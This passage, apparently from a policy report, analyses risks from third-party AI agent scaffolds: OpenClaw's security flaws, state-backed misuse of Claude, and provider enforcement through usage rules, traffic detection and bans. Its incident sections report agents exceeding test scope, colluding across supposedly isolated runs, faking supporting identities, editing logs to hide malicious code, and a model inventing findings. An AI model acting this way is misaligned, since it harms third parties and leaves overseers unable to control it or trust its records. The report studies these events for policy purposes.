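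The 37-point gap for Astra came from OpenAI's own features, so it doesn't measure what outsiders add to OpenAI's agent. Outside builders can use the same features through the API, and OpenAI recommends that they do, so a well-built third-party agent should perform nearly as well as OpenAI's. The gap shows how much a test in an unsuitable scaffold can underestimate a model. It doesn't directly measure risk, because the games have fixed rules and playing them harms nobody.

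Outside scaffolds also differ a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% in a general scaffold and 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for software work. GPT-5 went from 12% to 46% with the same change. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines entries on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software bugs. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds for a typical model was 15.6 points, compared with 12.0 points between the best and worst models for a typical scaffold.

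Those SWE-bench figures don't isolate the scaffold's effect, because different teams submitted the entries and some worked harder than others. Even repeat entries with the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by running three open-weight models in each of three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. A wider range of models or scaffolds would probably have raised the model and scaffold percentages.

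In that comparison, the scaffold mattered more for cost, as Li and colleagues also found. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore solve about twice as many tasks with the cheaper scaffold, and those tasks could be attacks.

The large gaps seem to arise mostly when a scaffold suits the task badly or leaves out something the model was trained to use. Well-designed scaffolds usually differ by a few points, which fits METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex were not clearly better than its own scaffolds. The gap may also be shrinking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports scores across scaffolds of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, the newer range mixes two models, and high scores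 leave less room for a scaffold to help.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. It also finds that agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test, though the second figure is very uncertain. With an outside scaffold that scores no higher overall than the provider's, a model could therefore succeed at a dangerous task it failed in the provider's tests, though none of these comparisons measured how often that happens.

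### OpenClaw's security record

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to a model. It can read files, run programs and use any accounts its owner gives it access to. It became very popular in early 2026.

Problems appeared quickly. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, reports that in January a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet. *ASTELD* (2026) compiles later counts. Within five months of OpenClaw's breakthrough, public trackers had listed more than 100 security advisories, including several for critical flaws, and observers had reported more than 500,000 copies reachable from the internet. More than 30,000 had serious security weaknesses, and attackers could have taken over at least 15,000 through known flaws.

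A successful attacker could do a lot of damage. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes one flaw that let an attacker take complete control of someone's OpenClaw and run programs on that person's computer without their approval. The agent had broad access so that it could be useful, and the attacker gained that same access.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested how well such agents resist attack. Of 205 attacks on QClaw, one of the variants, 113 succeeded, or about 55%. Attacks succeeded most often when they tried to gather information about the system, steal passwords or send data out. The paper attributes this to QClaw's weak protection of passwords and poor control over outgoing data, which are faults in the scaffold. These were laboratory attacks, so the 55% does not measure how many real users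 lost anything.

OpenClaw is the best evidence that a third-party scaffold can add risk without making the model more capable. The flaws and exposed control panels came from the software and the way people installed it, and would have existed with a weaker model too. But the counts of them measure opportunities for harm. They don't show how many owners were hacked, or how many would otherwise have used another flawed agent.

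### Spies and criminals using Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them and notified the victims where appropriate.

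Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. A rule requiring human approval would not have helped, because the people giving approval were the attackers. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which limited the operation because the group had to check its claims.

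GTG-1002 wrote its own framework to divide up and track the work, but ran it on Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent. The case is therefore hard to classify in the dispute over third-party agents, because outsiders ran the whole scaffold but built only part of it. If Anthropic had allowed access to Claude only through Claude Code, the attackers would still have had their main tool.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compare the case with 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk users used a similar range of techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's scaffold and expect scaffolds to distinguish the most dangerous attackers in future.

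That explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on one case. The score also includes the attacker's threat profile and the actual or potential impact, so a state-sponsored group that broke into government systems would have scored highly even with a simpler scaffold.

The wider dataset gives little reason to single out third-party scaffolds. About 80% of the banned users had misused Claude Code, and their risk scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only the chat window or the API. Guru and colleagues don't compare the 80% with the share of honest customers who use Claude Code, so the figure doesn't show that the product is especially dangerous.

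A year after the campaign, every type of attacker Anthropic investigated was using a similar approach, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which adds that publicly available frameworks reproduce much of the scaffolding. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In another case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

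These are the most serious confirmed harms in the record, and the people responsible intended them. The agents' contribution is harder to measure, because criminals were stealing customer databases long before they had AI, and Anthropic can describe how they used Claude but cannot observe what they would have done without it. The strongest evidence is about speed and staffing. Anthropic says individuals sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

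### Agents run by evaluators

Outside evaluators also run third-party agents, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. In late July 2026 the UK's AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the providers' filters for hacking requests, so it could measure the models' capabilities.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of the runs an agent acted outside the test and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented people to support it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close to causing it.

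AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The comparison is less reliable than the shares make it look. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in runs with correct instructions.

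AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

It is unclear whether the agents understood that their targets were real. This matters little to the maintainer, but it affects what can be inferred about ordinary use. The agents might behave better in a real office if they had believed the exercise was fictional, but might not if they knew the targets were real. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

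### Agents run by the providers

The largest incident involved OpenAI's own agents, which broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

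Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. The victim went public first even though OpenAI controlled the model, the scaffold and the computers they ran on, which should put a provider in the best position to notice such behaviour.

In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of these tests ran on 15 systems.

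These cases weaken the argument that a provider's agents should have more freedom because the provider knows them better, but they don't show that providers' agents are more dangerous than outsiders'. Providers run the newest models in very large numbers, often on hacking tasks and with safeguards reduced, so they have far more opportunities for this kind of accident than someone using an agent to sort email.

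### What agent builders disclose

Incidents would be easier to interpret if builders published how they test their agents, but most publish very little. The latest AI Agent Index covers thirty agents as of 31 December 2025, just before OpenClaw became popular. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and they found no information about outside testing for 23. Only nine had documentation of a sealed-off environment to limit the damage from a mistake.

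Model providers disclose more than other builders. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself and not just the underlying model, and all four came from model providers: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Among agents for business workflows, 66% of the safety information the Index looked for was missing, compared with 44% for chat-based agents.

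This supports requiring third-party builders to publish what the providers already publish, though a lack of published tests doesn't prove that a builder ran none. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves, and only four companies sent substantive corrections. Disclosure is also different from safety. The Index records security incidents or concerns for eight agents, including Claude Code and ChatGPT as well as products from companies that disclosed much less.

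### Which restrictions the incidents support

A restriction that applied only to third parties would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Taken literally, it would also have stopped AISI's tests, which are one of the few ways people outside the companies can learn that models behave like this. It would have covered OpenClaw, but a milder rule would deal with most of what went wrong there. Such a rule could, for example, require widely distributed agents to come with secure settings and their builders to fix serious flaws promptly.

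There is a stronger case for rules that cover every agent with similar access, whoever runs it. AISI blames open internet access, a lack of live monitoring, a very hard task and instructions that did not rule out targeting people. All four could occur just as easily when a provider, a bank or a hobbyist runs an agent. AISI now plans to justify internet access each time it allows it, and to monitor its tests as they run. A company using a capable agent on its own network could do the same.

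Some evidence also supports tying restrictions to a model's capability. AISI gave seven models the same kind of challenge, and the two that misbehaved were among the strongest available. This is the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison, but it was a single test in which the runs influenced one another, and a model's training may matter as much as its strength.

By contrast, a rule that covered only the most capable models would not have affected the deliberate attacks in Anthropic's September report, which used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of someone training another model on Claude's outputs. Fable's safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable was publicly available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and the report would not include attackers who avoided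 detection.

The evidence favours reducing accidents by controlling any agent that combines a very capable model with broad access, and reducing crime by monitoring how people use even ordinary models. Neither conclusion depends much on whether a third party or the provider wrote the scaffold.

### How reporting bias could distort the record

The organisations that report the most incidents have good monitoring, a public role or a victim who has already spoken publicly. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI can all search their logs after an incident. A small business whose agent deletes a client's files may never tell anyone, and the owner of an OpenClaw agent may not know it has been hijacked. Third-party agents could therefore be causing more harm than the record shows, through many small unreported incidents.

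Some biases in the evidence make third-party agents look riskier than they are. OpenClaw is famous and its code is public, so many researchers look for flaws in it and publish what they find. A company that sells a closed agent can fix a flaw without disclosing it. A buyer could therefore infer very little about which is safer from more than 100 advisories for OpenClaw and none for an obscure competitor.

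Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and it says it chose the cases in its September report because they were notable rather than typical. The report therefore can't show how common such attacks are. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with any provider.

In the study of 832 banned accounts, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, though they also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered.

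Above all, nobody has a good count of how often agents run without incident. Nine bad runs out of 43 give a rate, though a shaky one. There is no equivalent figure for OpenClaw, Claude Code or any other agent in ordinary use. Providers could fill part of this gap by publishing how many hours agents run on their models and how many serious incidents they confirm, with separate figures for their own scaffolds and outsiders' scaffolds. To do this, they would have to identify traffic from outside agents, which they cannot always do.

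## Enforcement by the model's provider

The provider of a hosted model controls the model that a third-party agent's scaffold has to call, though not the scaffold itself. The provider can write rules into the customer's contract, verify the customer's identity and monitor incoming requests. If it decides that the customer has broken a rule, it can warn the customer, slow the service, or suspend or ban the account. The hardest part of enforcement is usually working out what kind of program sent the requests.

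### What the contracts forbid

Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* explains that providers make their usage rules binding by putting them in their terms of service or in a model's licence. Most of the rules forbid certain content or purposes, such as malware, scams and harassment. They apply whether a person or a program wrote the request.

Anthropic mainly takes this approach to agents. Its *Usage Policy* has prohibitions for everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for certain other cases, including agents. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) gives examples of how the general rules apply to agents, such as a ban on using them for surveillance or unauthorised data collection. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* also announced a section against breaking into computers and networks, which still allows people to look for flaws with the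 system owner's consent. These rules allow an agent to book train tickets but not to secretly track a former partner, whoever wrote its scaffold.

Some rules limit autonomy directly. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as employment and credit, without human review. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has had a similar rule since December 2024. Klyman found an older and more precise rule at AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, which barred customers from automatically posting its model's text on any public site where more than 100 people might see it.

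A provider can hardly check compliance with such rules from its own servers. If a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, the provider may see the model's recommendation but cannot see whether an employee read it before the bank sent a rejection letter. Klyman still expects clear rules to influence most customers, because most are not trying to do harm.

### Who gets an account

When OpenAI opened its GPT-3 API in June 2020, it admitted developers from a waiting list and required them to get its approval before launching an application. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021. According to the change log in its usage policies, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register applications that November, less than five months before Auto-GPT appeared. It said it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

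OpenAI's old review of applications might not have caught Auto-GPT. Each user ran it from their own OpenAI account, so OpenAI would have seen thousands of separate customers and no single application to review. Such reviews work better when a company runs its product from one account, but they delay every honest developer.

Providers now check the customer more often than the product. In April 2025 OpenAI began verifying organisations that want to use its most advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation has to supply a government ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it was responding to a small minority of developers who deliberately broke its rules.

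An identity check gives the provider someone to contact about an agent and makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. It doesn't show what the customer will build. For vetted access to cyber models, providers also ask about purpose, but even a truthful applicant may start a different project a year later.

Many people also use a model through another company. Klyman lists cloud services and other platforms that distribute models under their own contracts with developers. The provider may know only that company and has to rely on it to check its customers and act on complaints. Those contracts are often private, so the published usage policy may not describe what a large customer is allowed to do.

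### Why an agent is hard to recognise

Customers do not have to tell a model's provider what kind of program is sending their API requests. A request usually contains the name of a model, the conversation so far and some settings, and it may also include definitions of the tools the model can call. A chat program sends a request whenever its user writes a message. A batch job that sorts 50,000 customer reviews sends one for each review, and an agent sends one after each step of its task.

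| Sign | Chat program | Batch job | Agent | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | None, or a few such as web search | Often none | Nearly always some | Many chat programs can now search the web and run code |
| Timing | Pauses while a person reads and types | Many unrelated requests at once | Each request soon follows the last reply | A slow website delays an agent, and some people reply quickly |
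| Volume | Usually low | Very high for a short time | High for hours or days | One account may serve thousands of chat users |
| Declared client | The app's name | Often a standard programming library | Often the same library, or the scaffold's name | The program supplies this information itself |

The provider learns more by looking at several requests together. If 200 requests in a row each return the result of a tool call the model made a few seconds earlier, the sender is very probably running an agent loop. This doesn't show that the agent is forbidden, because the provider's own coding agent produces the same pattern, as does an outside agent whose operator reads every command.

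A rule against running agents unattended is especially hard for a provider to enforce, because it can count an agent's steps but cannot see whether anyone is watching them. Auto-GPT, for example, sent much the same requests whether its operator approved each command or had turned on continuous mode. The main difference was the pause while the operator typed "y", and a slow web page could cause a similar pause.

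Some information never reaches the provider. The scaffold may block a command the model requested, or run one the model never suggested. The provider sees tool results only in the form the scaffold sends. It doesn't see which passwords the scaffold holds, and it may not learn the operator's real goal if the scaffold sends the model one small task at a time. If an agent divides its work between two companies' models, each company receives only part of the record. Some operators also disguise the signs providers look for.

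### How many flags are correct

When few accounts break the rule, most of the accounts that even a good detector flags can be innocent. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them run a barred agent. If its detector catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 950 accounts correctly and 9,990 wrongly. Only about 9% of its flags are correct, and if the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban more than ten innocent customers for each one running a barred agent.

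Reducing the wrong flags, or checking each flagged account again before acting, would help far more than catching more of the barred agents, which would help little. If a detector caught all 1,000 but wrongly flagged 1% of the other accounts, about 9% of its flags would still be correct.

The table adds a second check that confirms 90% of the rightly flagged accounts. In one version, the check uses new evidence and confirms 2% of the wrongly flagged accounts. In the other, it relies on much the same signs as the detector and confirms 50% of them. All these rates are illustrative.

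| Method | Barred agents caught | Innocent accounts caught | Share of results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Better detector, wrongly flags 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| First detector, then a check using new evidence | 855 | 200 | 81% |
| First detector, then a check using similar signs | 855 | 4,995 | 15% |

The second check therefore helps only if it uses evidence the detector did not. If the detector flags a company because its software tests make thousands of tool calls every night, another program that counts tool calls will probably flag it too. Someone who reads the requests, or asks the company what it is doing, can clear it quickly. The provider may have no requests to read for customers whose data it does not keep. A second check also lets some barred agents through, so in this example the provider misses 145 of them instead of 50.

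Reviewing 10,940 flagged accounts once by hand, at ten minutes each, would take more than 1,800 hours, so a provider has an incentive to automate most of the second check as well. OpenAI has built a similar system to monitor risky work by its own agents. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it generates text and pass anything worrying to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the activity.

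That system looks for conduct such as data theft or destructive behaviour, which is often easier to recognise than a type of program. It would work less well on a customer's agent, because OpenAI knows what its own agents are permitted to do but may not know what a customer has permitted. A command to delete a database, for example, could be routine maintenance for one customer and sabotage for another.

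The share of correct flags also depends on how many accounts break the rule. If a provider banned all third-party agents and 100,000 of its accounts ran one, the original detector would correctly flag 95,000 accounts and wrongly flag 9,000, so about 91% of its flags would be correct. A general ban is therefore easier to enforce accurately than a ban on a rare kind of agent. But it would be a much worse rule, because most of the 95,000 accounts would probably be doing nothing harmful.

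### From a warning to a ban

A provider can choose a milder penalty when it is less sure that a user has broken its rules. An older version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says the company may "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a violator's access. Throttling, or slowing the service, works well against an agent that sends spam, because the harm depends on volume, but it does little to stop an intruder who needs only a few hundred requests.

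When a provider suspends an account, it stops the agent and everything else that runs on that account. If an agent builder serves 5,000 small businesses from one account, and one of them uses its agent to harass people, suspending the builder would also cut off the other 4,999. The provider could instead ask the builder to remove the offender, but this works only if the builder can identify its users and is willing to act.

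The provider can also stop a single task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour. This can interrupt long agent tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the flagged action. For API customers the task stops, so a mistake can disrupt a third-party agent more than OpenAI's own. For example, an agent stopped halfway through moving a company's files may leave them harder to use than before.

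Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for suspected distillation (training on its models' outputs), and shares signs of such campaigns with other providers. OpenAI can investigate these accounts as a group because they often work together, but an ordinary customer running one barred agent leaves no such pattern of coordination. The report does not include the number of accounts OpenAI flagged by mistake.

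A provider can also make the model less useful for the forbidden purpose, whichever program is calling it. The model's hidden reasoning is among the most valuable material for distillation. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the result holds up in real use, this protection extends to accounts that no detector has flagged.

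Customers may learn little about how a provider makes enforcement decisions. Klyman reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, and only two gave users any reason when they enforced them. The EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose their usage policies to companies that build on their models, but doesn't require them to enforce those policies. China's 2023 rules require providers to respond to illegal use with measures such as warnings, reduced functions or suspension.

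### Outside agents on flat-fee subscriptions

In early 2026, Anthropic and Google both restricted the use of third-party agents with subscriptions, where a customer pays a fixed monthly fee and the provider bears the cost of heavy use. An API customer normally pays for each token, so an agent's operator pays more the longer it runs.

In January Anthropic began blocking outside programs that used a subscriber's login while presenting themselves as Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, wrote on X that these programs produced unusual traffic without the usage data that Claude Code sends, which made it hard to help subscribers who had problems. Anthropic's filters had also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company said it was reversing those bans. VentureBeat, a technology news site, calls the new method "client fingerprinting", a general term for identifying software by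 features of its requests.

Fingerprinting avoids much of the difficulty of deciding whether a program is an agent. Anthropic only had to determine whether the program was really Claude Code, which Anthropic writes and can change. The method is much less useful for the API, where customers are supposed to connect their own software.

Anthropic also revised its consumer terms in February to cover logins through outside agents, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* (2026). In April it stopped covering the use of third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw under its subscriptions. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that subscribers could still connect those tools to Claude, but had to pay through the API or a pay-as-you-go scheme. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said, "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns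 of these third-party tools." He said the company was giving priority to customers of its own products and its API.

A flat $20 subscription had let people run OpenClaw almost continuously, which could lose the provider money. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and by then worked for OpenAI, said he had urged Anthropic to reconsider, and he shared workarounds. Some users looked into running models on their own computers, where no provider could monitor them.

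Google acted more abruptly, cutting off people over the weekend before 23 February who had used Antigravity, its coding platform, to run its Gemini models through OpenClaw. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for others. But he acknowledged that some of the people affected had not known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to return.

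VentureBeat reports that the cut-off affected subscribers paying $250 a month. Some users said they had lost their entire Google accounts, but Google said it had cut access only to Antigravity. Steinberger responded by announcing that OpenClaw would drop support for Google. A provider that also sells email and file storage could do much more harm with a mistaken ban than a company that sells only a model, so it has good reason to limit a ban to the product involved.

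Anthropic had made outside agents more expensive for subscribers but still allowed those agents to use its API, and Google said it did not intend a permanent ban. VentureBeat's evidence therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion that the era of bringing your own agent to a frontier model is ending.

### OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's access

Cursor is a coding tool that lets developers choose between models from several companies. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it planned to stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November and would not provide new ones in the meantime. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of owner.

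OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and said that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also mentioned its responsibility for how customers would use Astra, which it was about to release. It did not accuse Cursor's agents of harming anyone, and it praised Cursor's team and product.

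Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), this would have worked for chat and for agent requests made in the editor, but not for autocomplete, background agents or automations. The plan would therefore have removed some of the features that run with the least supervision, though OpenAI did not give that as a reason. Developers could also have installed OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, inside Cursor.

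Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) quotes his complaint that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". With so little traffic affected, most of Cursor's users would probably have coped with losing access to them. The same may not be true for a smaller builder that relies on one provider for everything.

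The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family. Its earlier contract gave users no access to Astra.

The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the new agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX and its users may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the price, and outsiders cannot tell whether the protections address the problem that OpenAI described in August. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's suggestions that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell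 it computing power. Neither suggestion has been confirmed.

### Separating safety from cost and competition

The two subscription cases were mainly about cost and capacity. OpenClaw already had a poor security record when Anthropic and Google acted, but neither company gave that as its reason. Anthropic also kept serving the same agent to anyone who paid the higher API price, which a restriction meant to prevent harm would have had to block too.

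Charging more may still reduce some risks. If fewer people leave poorly secured agents running all day, fewer attackers will find one to hijack. But the higher price discourages hobbyists far more than it discourages criminals who expect to profit from an attack. It may also lead some people to run models on their own computers instead.

Cost and competition are harder to separate. Anthropic had limited its own Claude Code the year before because some people were running it around the clock, which supports the cost explanation. But after April, the flat fee still covered Claude Code but no longer covered outside agents. Someone choosing between two equally good agents would have a strong financial reason to choose Anthropic's, even if Anthropic acted only to save computing power. Anthropic could remove that incentive by applying the same usage limit to every agent and charging anyone who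 exceeds it.

OpenAI's case against Cursor was mostly about trust in a business partner, with some concern for safety. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. The effect on Codex seems likely, but OpenAI would have let developers keep using its models in Cursor through the API, which is an odd way to shut out a competitor. That arrangement would make more sense if OpenAI wanted a direct contract with each developer because it no longer trusted Cursor. The sudden agreement in December leaves OpenAI's main motive unclear.

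For safety, a provider would do better to write rules about conduct that apply however the customer pays. A rule against breaking into other people's computers is easier to enforce than a rule against unattended agents, because investigators can find much more evidence of violations in the requests.

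## Controls that do not depend on the provider

A model's provider sees the requests an agent sends to the model, while a shop sees what the agent orders and a bank sees where it sends money. Shops and banks can turn an agent away whichever model it uses, even a model running on the operator's own computer, but they first have to recognise the agent. If they let it in and it causes harm, someone has to work out who is responsible.

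### Identifiers and agent cards

An agent identifier is a label that an agent attaches to its requests or other output to show that it is an agent, and perhaps which one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examines identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. For a web request, the identifier could be an extra line in the technical information sent with it. For an image, it could be a watermark, though a hostile user may easily remove it.

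The identifier can lead to an "agent card", which describes the underlying model, this agent's goal, tools and permissions, and the people behind it. A shop may only need to know that a company it recognises runs the agent, but a bank may want to know who the user is. Chan and colleagues think the card should contain more detail for riskier activities, because a detailed card also reveals a lot about the user.

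Anyone can copy a plain label, so some companies sign their agents' requests. The company uses a secret key to sign each request, and websites use the matching public key to check that the request came from that company. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. A valid signature doesn't show that the agent will behave well or that its user is honest.

Small builders would need identifiers too. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. A similar service for agents would suit hobbyists, but it would probably issue identifiers to criminals as well. If a shop blocked a criminal's identifier after one bad experience, the criminal could apply for another.

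### Two purchases

Suppose a user asks an agent that carries an identifier to buy one kettle for up to £40. The company that runs the agent signs the agent's request to the shop. The shop checks the signature, reads the spending limit on the agent card and lets the agent order. Because of a fault, the agent orders three kettles at £35 each. The payment firm compares the £105 total with the £40 limit and declines the payment.

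If the agent instead orders a single kettle of the wrong kind, the payment goes through, because payment firms usually see the shop and the amount but not the goods. The user complains, and the shop passes the identifier to the company that runs the agent. The company's log shows that the user asked for an electric kettle and the agent chose one for a gas stove. The user now has good evidence that the agent made the mistake.

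Another agent gets the same instruction but carries no identifier. It opens an ordinary browser, logs in with the user's password and pays with the card saved in the account. When it orders three kettles, the shop sees a returning customer and the payment firm sees a modest purchase at a familiar shop, so neither stops the order. The user later disputes the charge, but the shop's records show the right password and the usual card. Any log the agent kept is on the user's computer, so the shop has little reason to trust it.

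The identifier helps only if the shop and the payment firm both read it and agree on what it means. Visa and Mastercard each announced a system for agent payments in 2025. Mastercard's gives the agent its own payment token, so a bank can tell the agent's purchases from the user's and could cancel the token without cancelling the card. Payment firms have no such control over an agent that causes harm without buying anything.

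### Monitoring, logs and registers

Whoever runs an agent can also check its actions as they happen. Chan and colleagues think this works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on using a certain tool. The checks do not require stored records, so a company can run them for customers who refuse to let it keep their data. When a check flags an action, the company can pause the agent until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud.

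Some problems appear only when many agents act at once. One agent moving money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but thousands doing the same could overload a bank. Identifiers let a monitor see which agents are involved. But each company normally monitors only its own agents, so somebody would have to combine the companies' data.

Logs are more useful for harms that develop slowly. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff. Any bias might become visible only after years, and perhaps only when someone compares many companies, so the logs may have to outlast the agent.

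The company running the agent has the fullest record. A website records only its own side of the exchange, but its copy is valuable because an agent or its operator might tamper with the main record. In one of AISI's July tests, an agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A log held by someone else would have kept the original entries.

A log of everything an agent did may also be a fairly complete record of its user's life. Chan and colleagues would give investigators only the information they need. For example, investigators would get summary statistics for a general inquiry, and identifiable records only for a specific case with a compelling reason.

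A register would give officials a list of agents or of the companies responsible for them. A list of every running agent would be out of date almost immediately, because agents can start further agents. Registering companies that run agents on a large scale would be more practical. Chan and colleagues cite a similar threshold in US finance, where the commodities regulator collects identifying information about traders above a certain size. China already requires companies to file details of public AI services that could influence public opinion.

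Officials can use a register to find out whom to contact, but it does little to stop unregistered agents unless websites and banks refuse to deal with them. If they did refuse, users might have to choose among a few certified companies, whose agents could suit them badly or collect too much data about them. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers only for the riskiest services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. They also suggest that courts deciding liability consider whether the operator followed the rules.

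### Websites and Amazon's case against Perplexity

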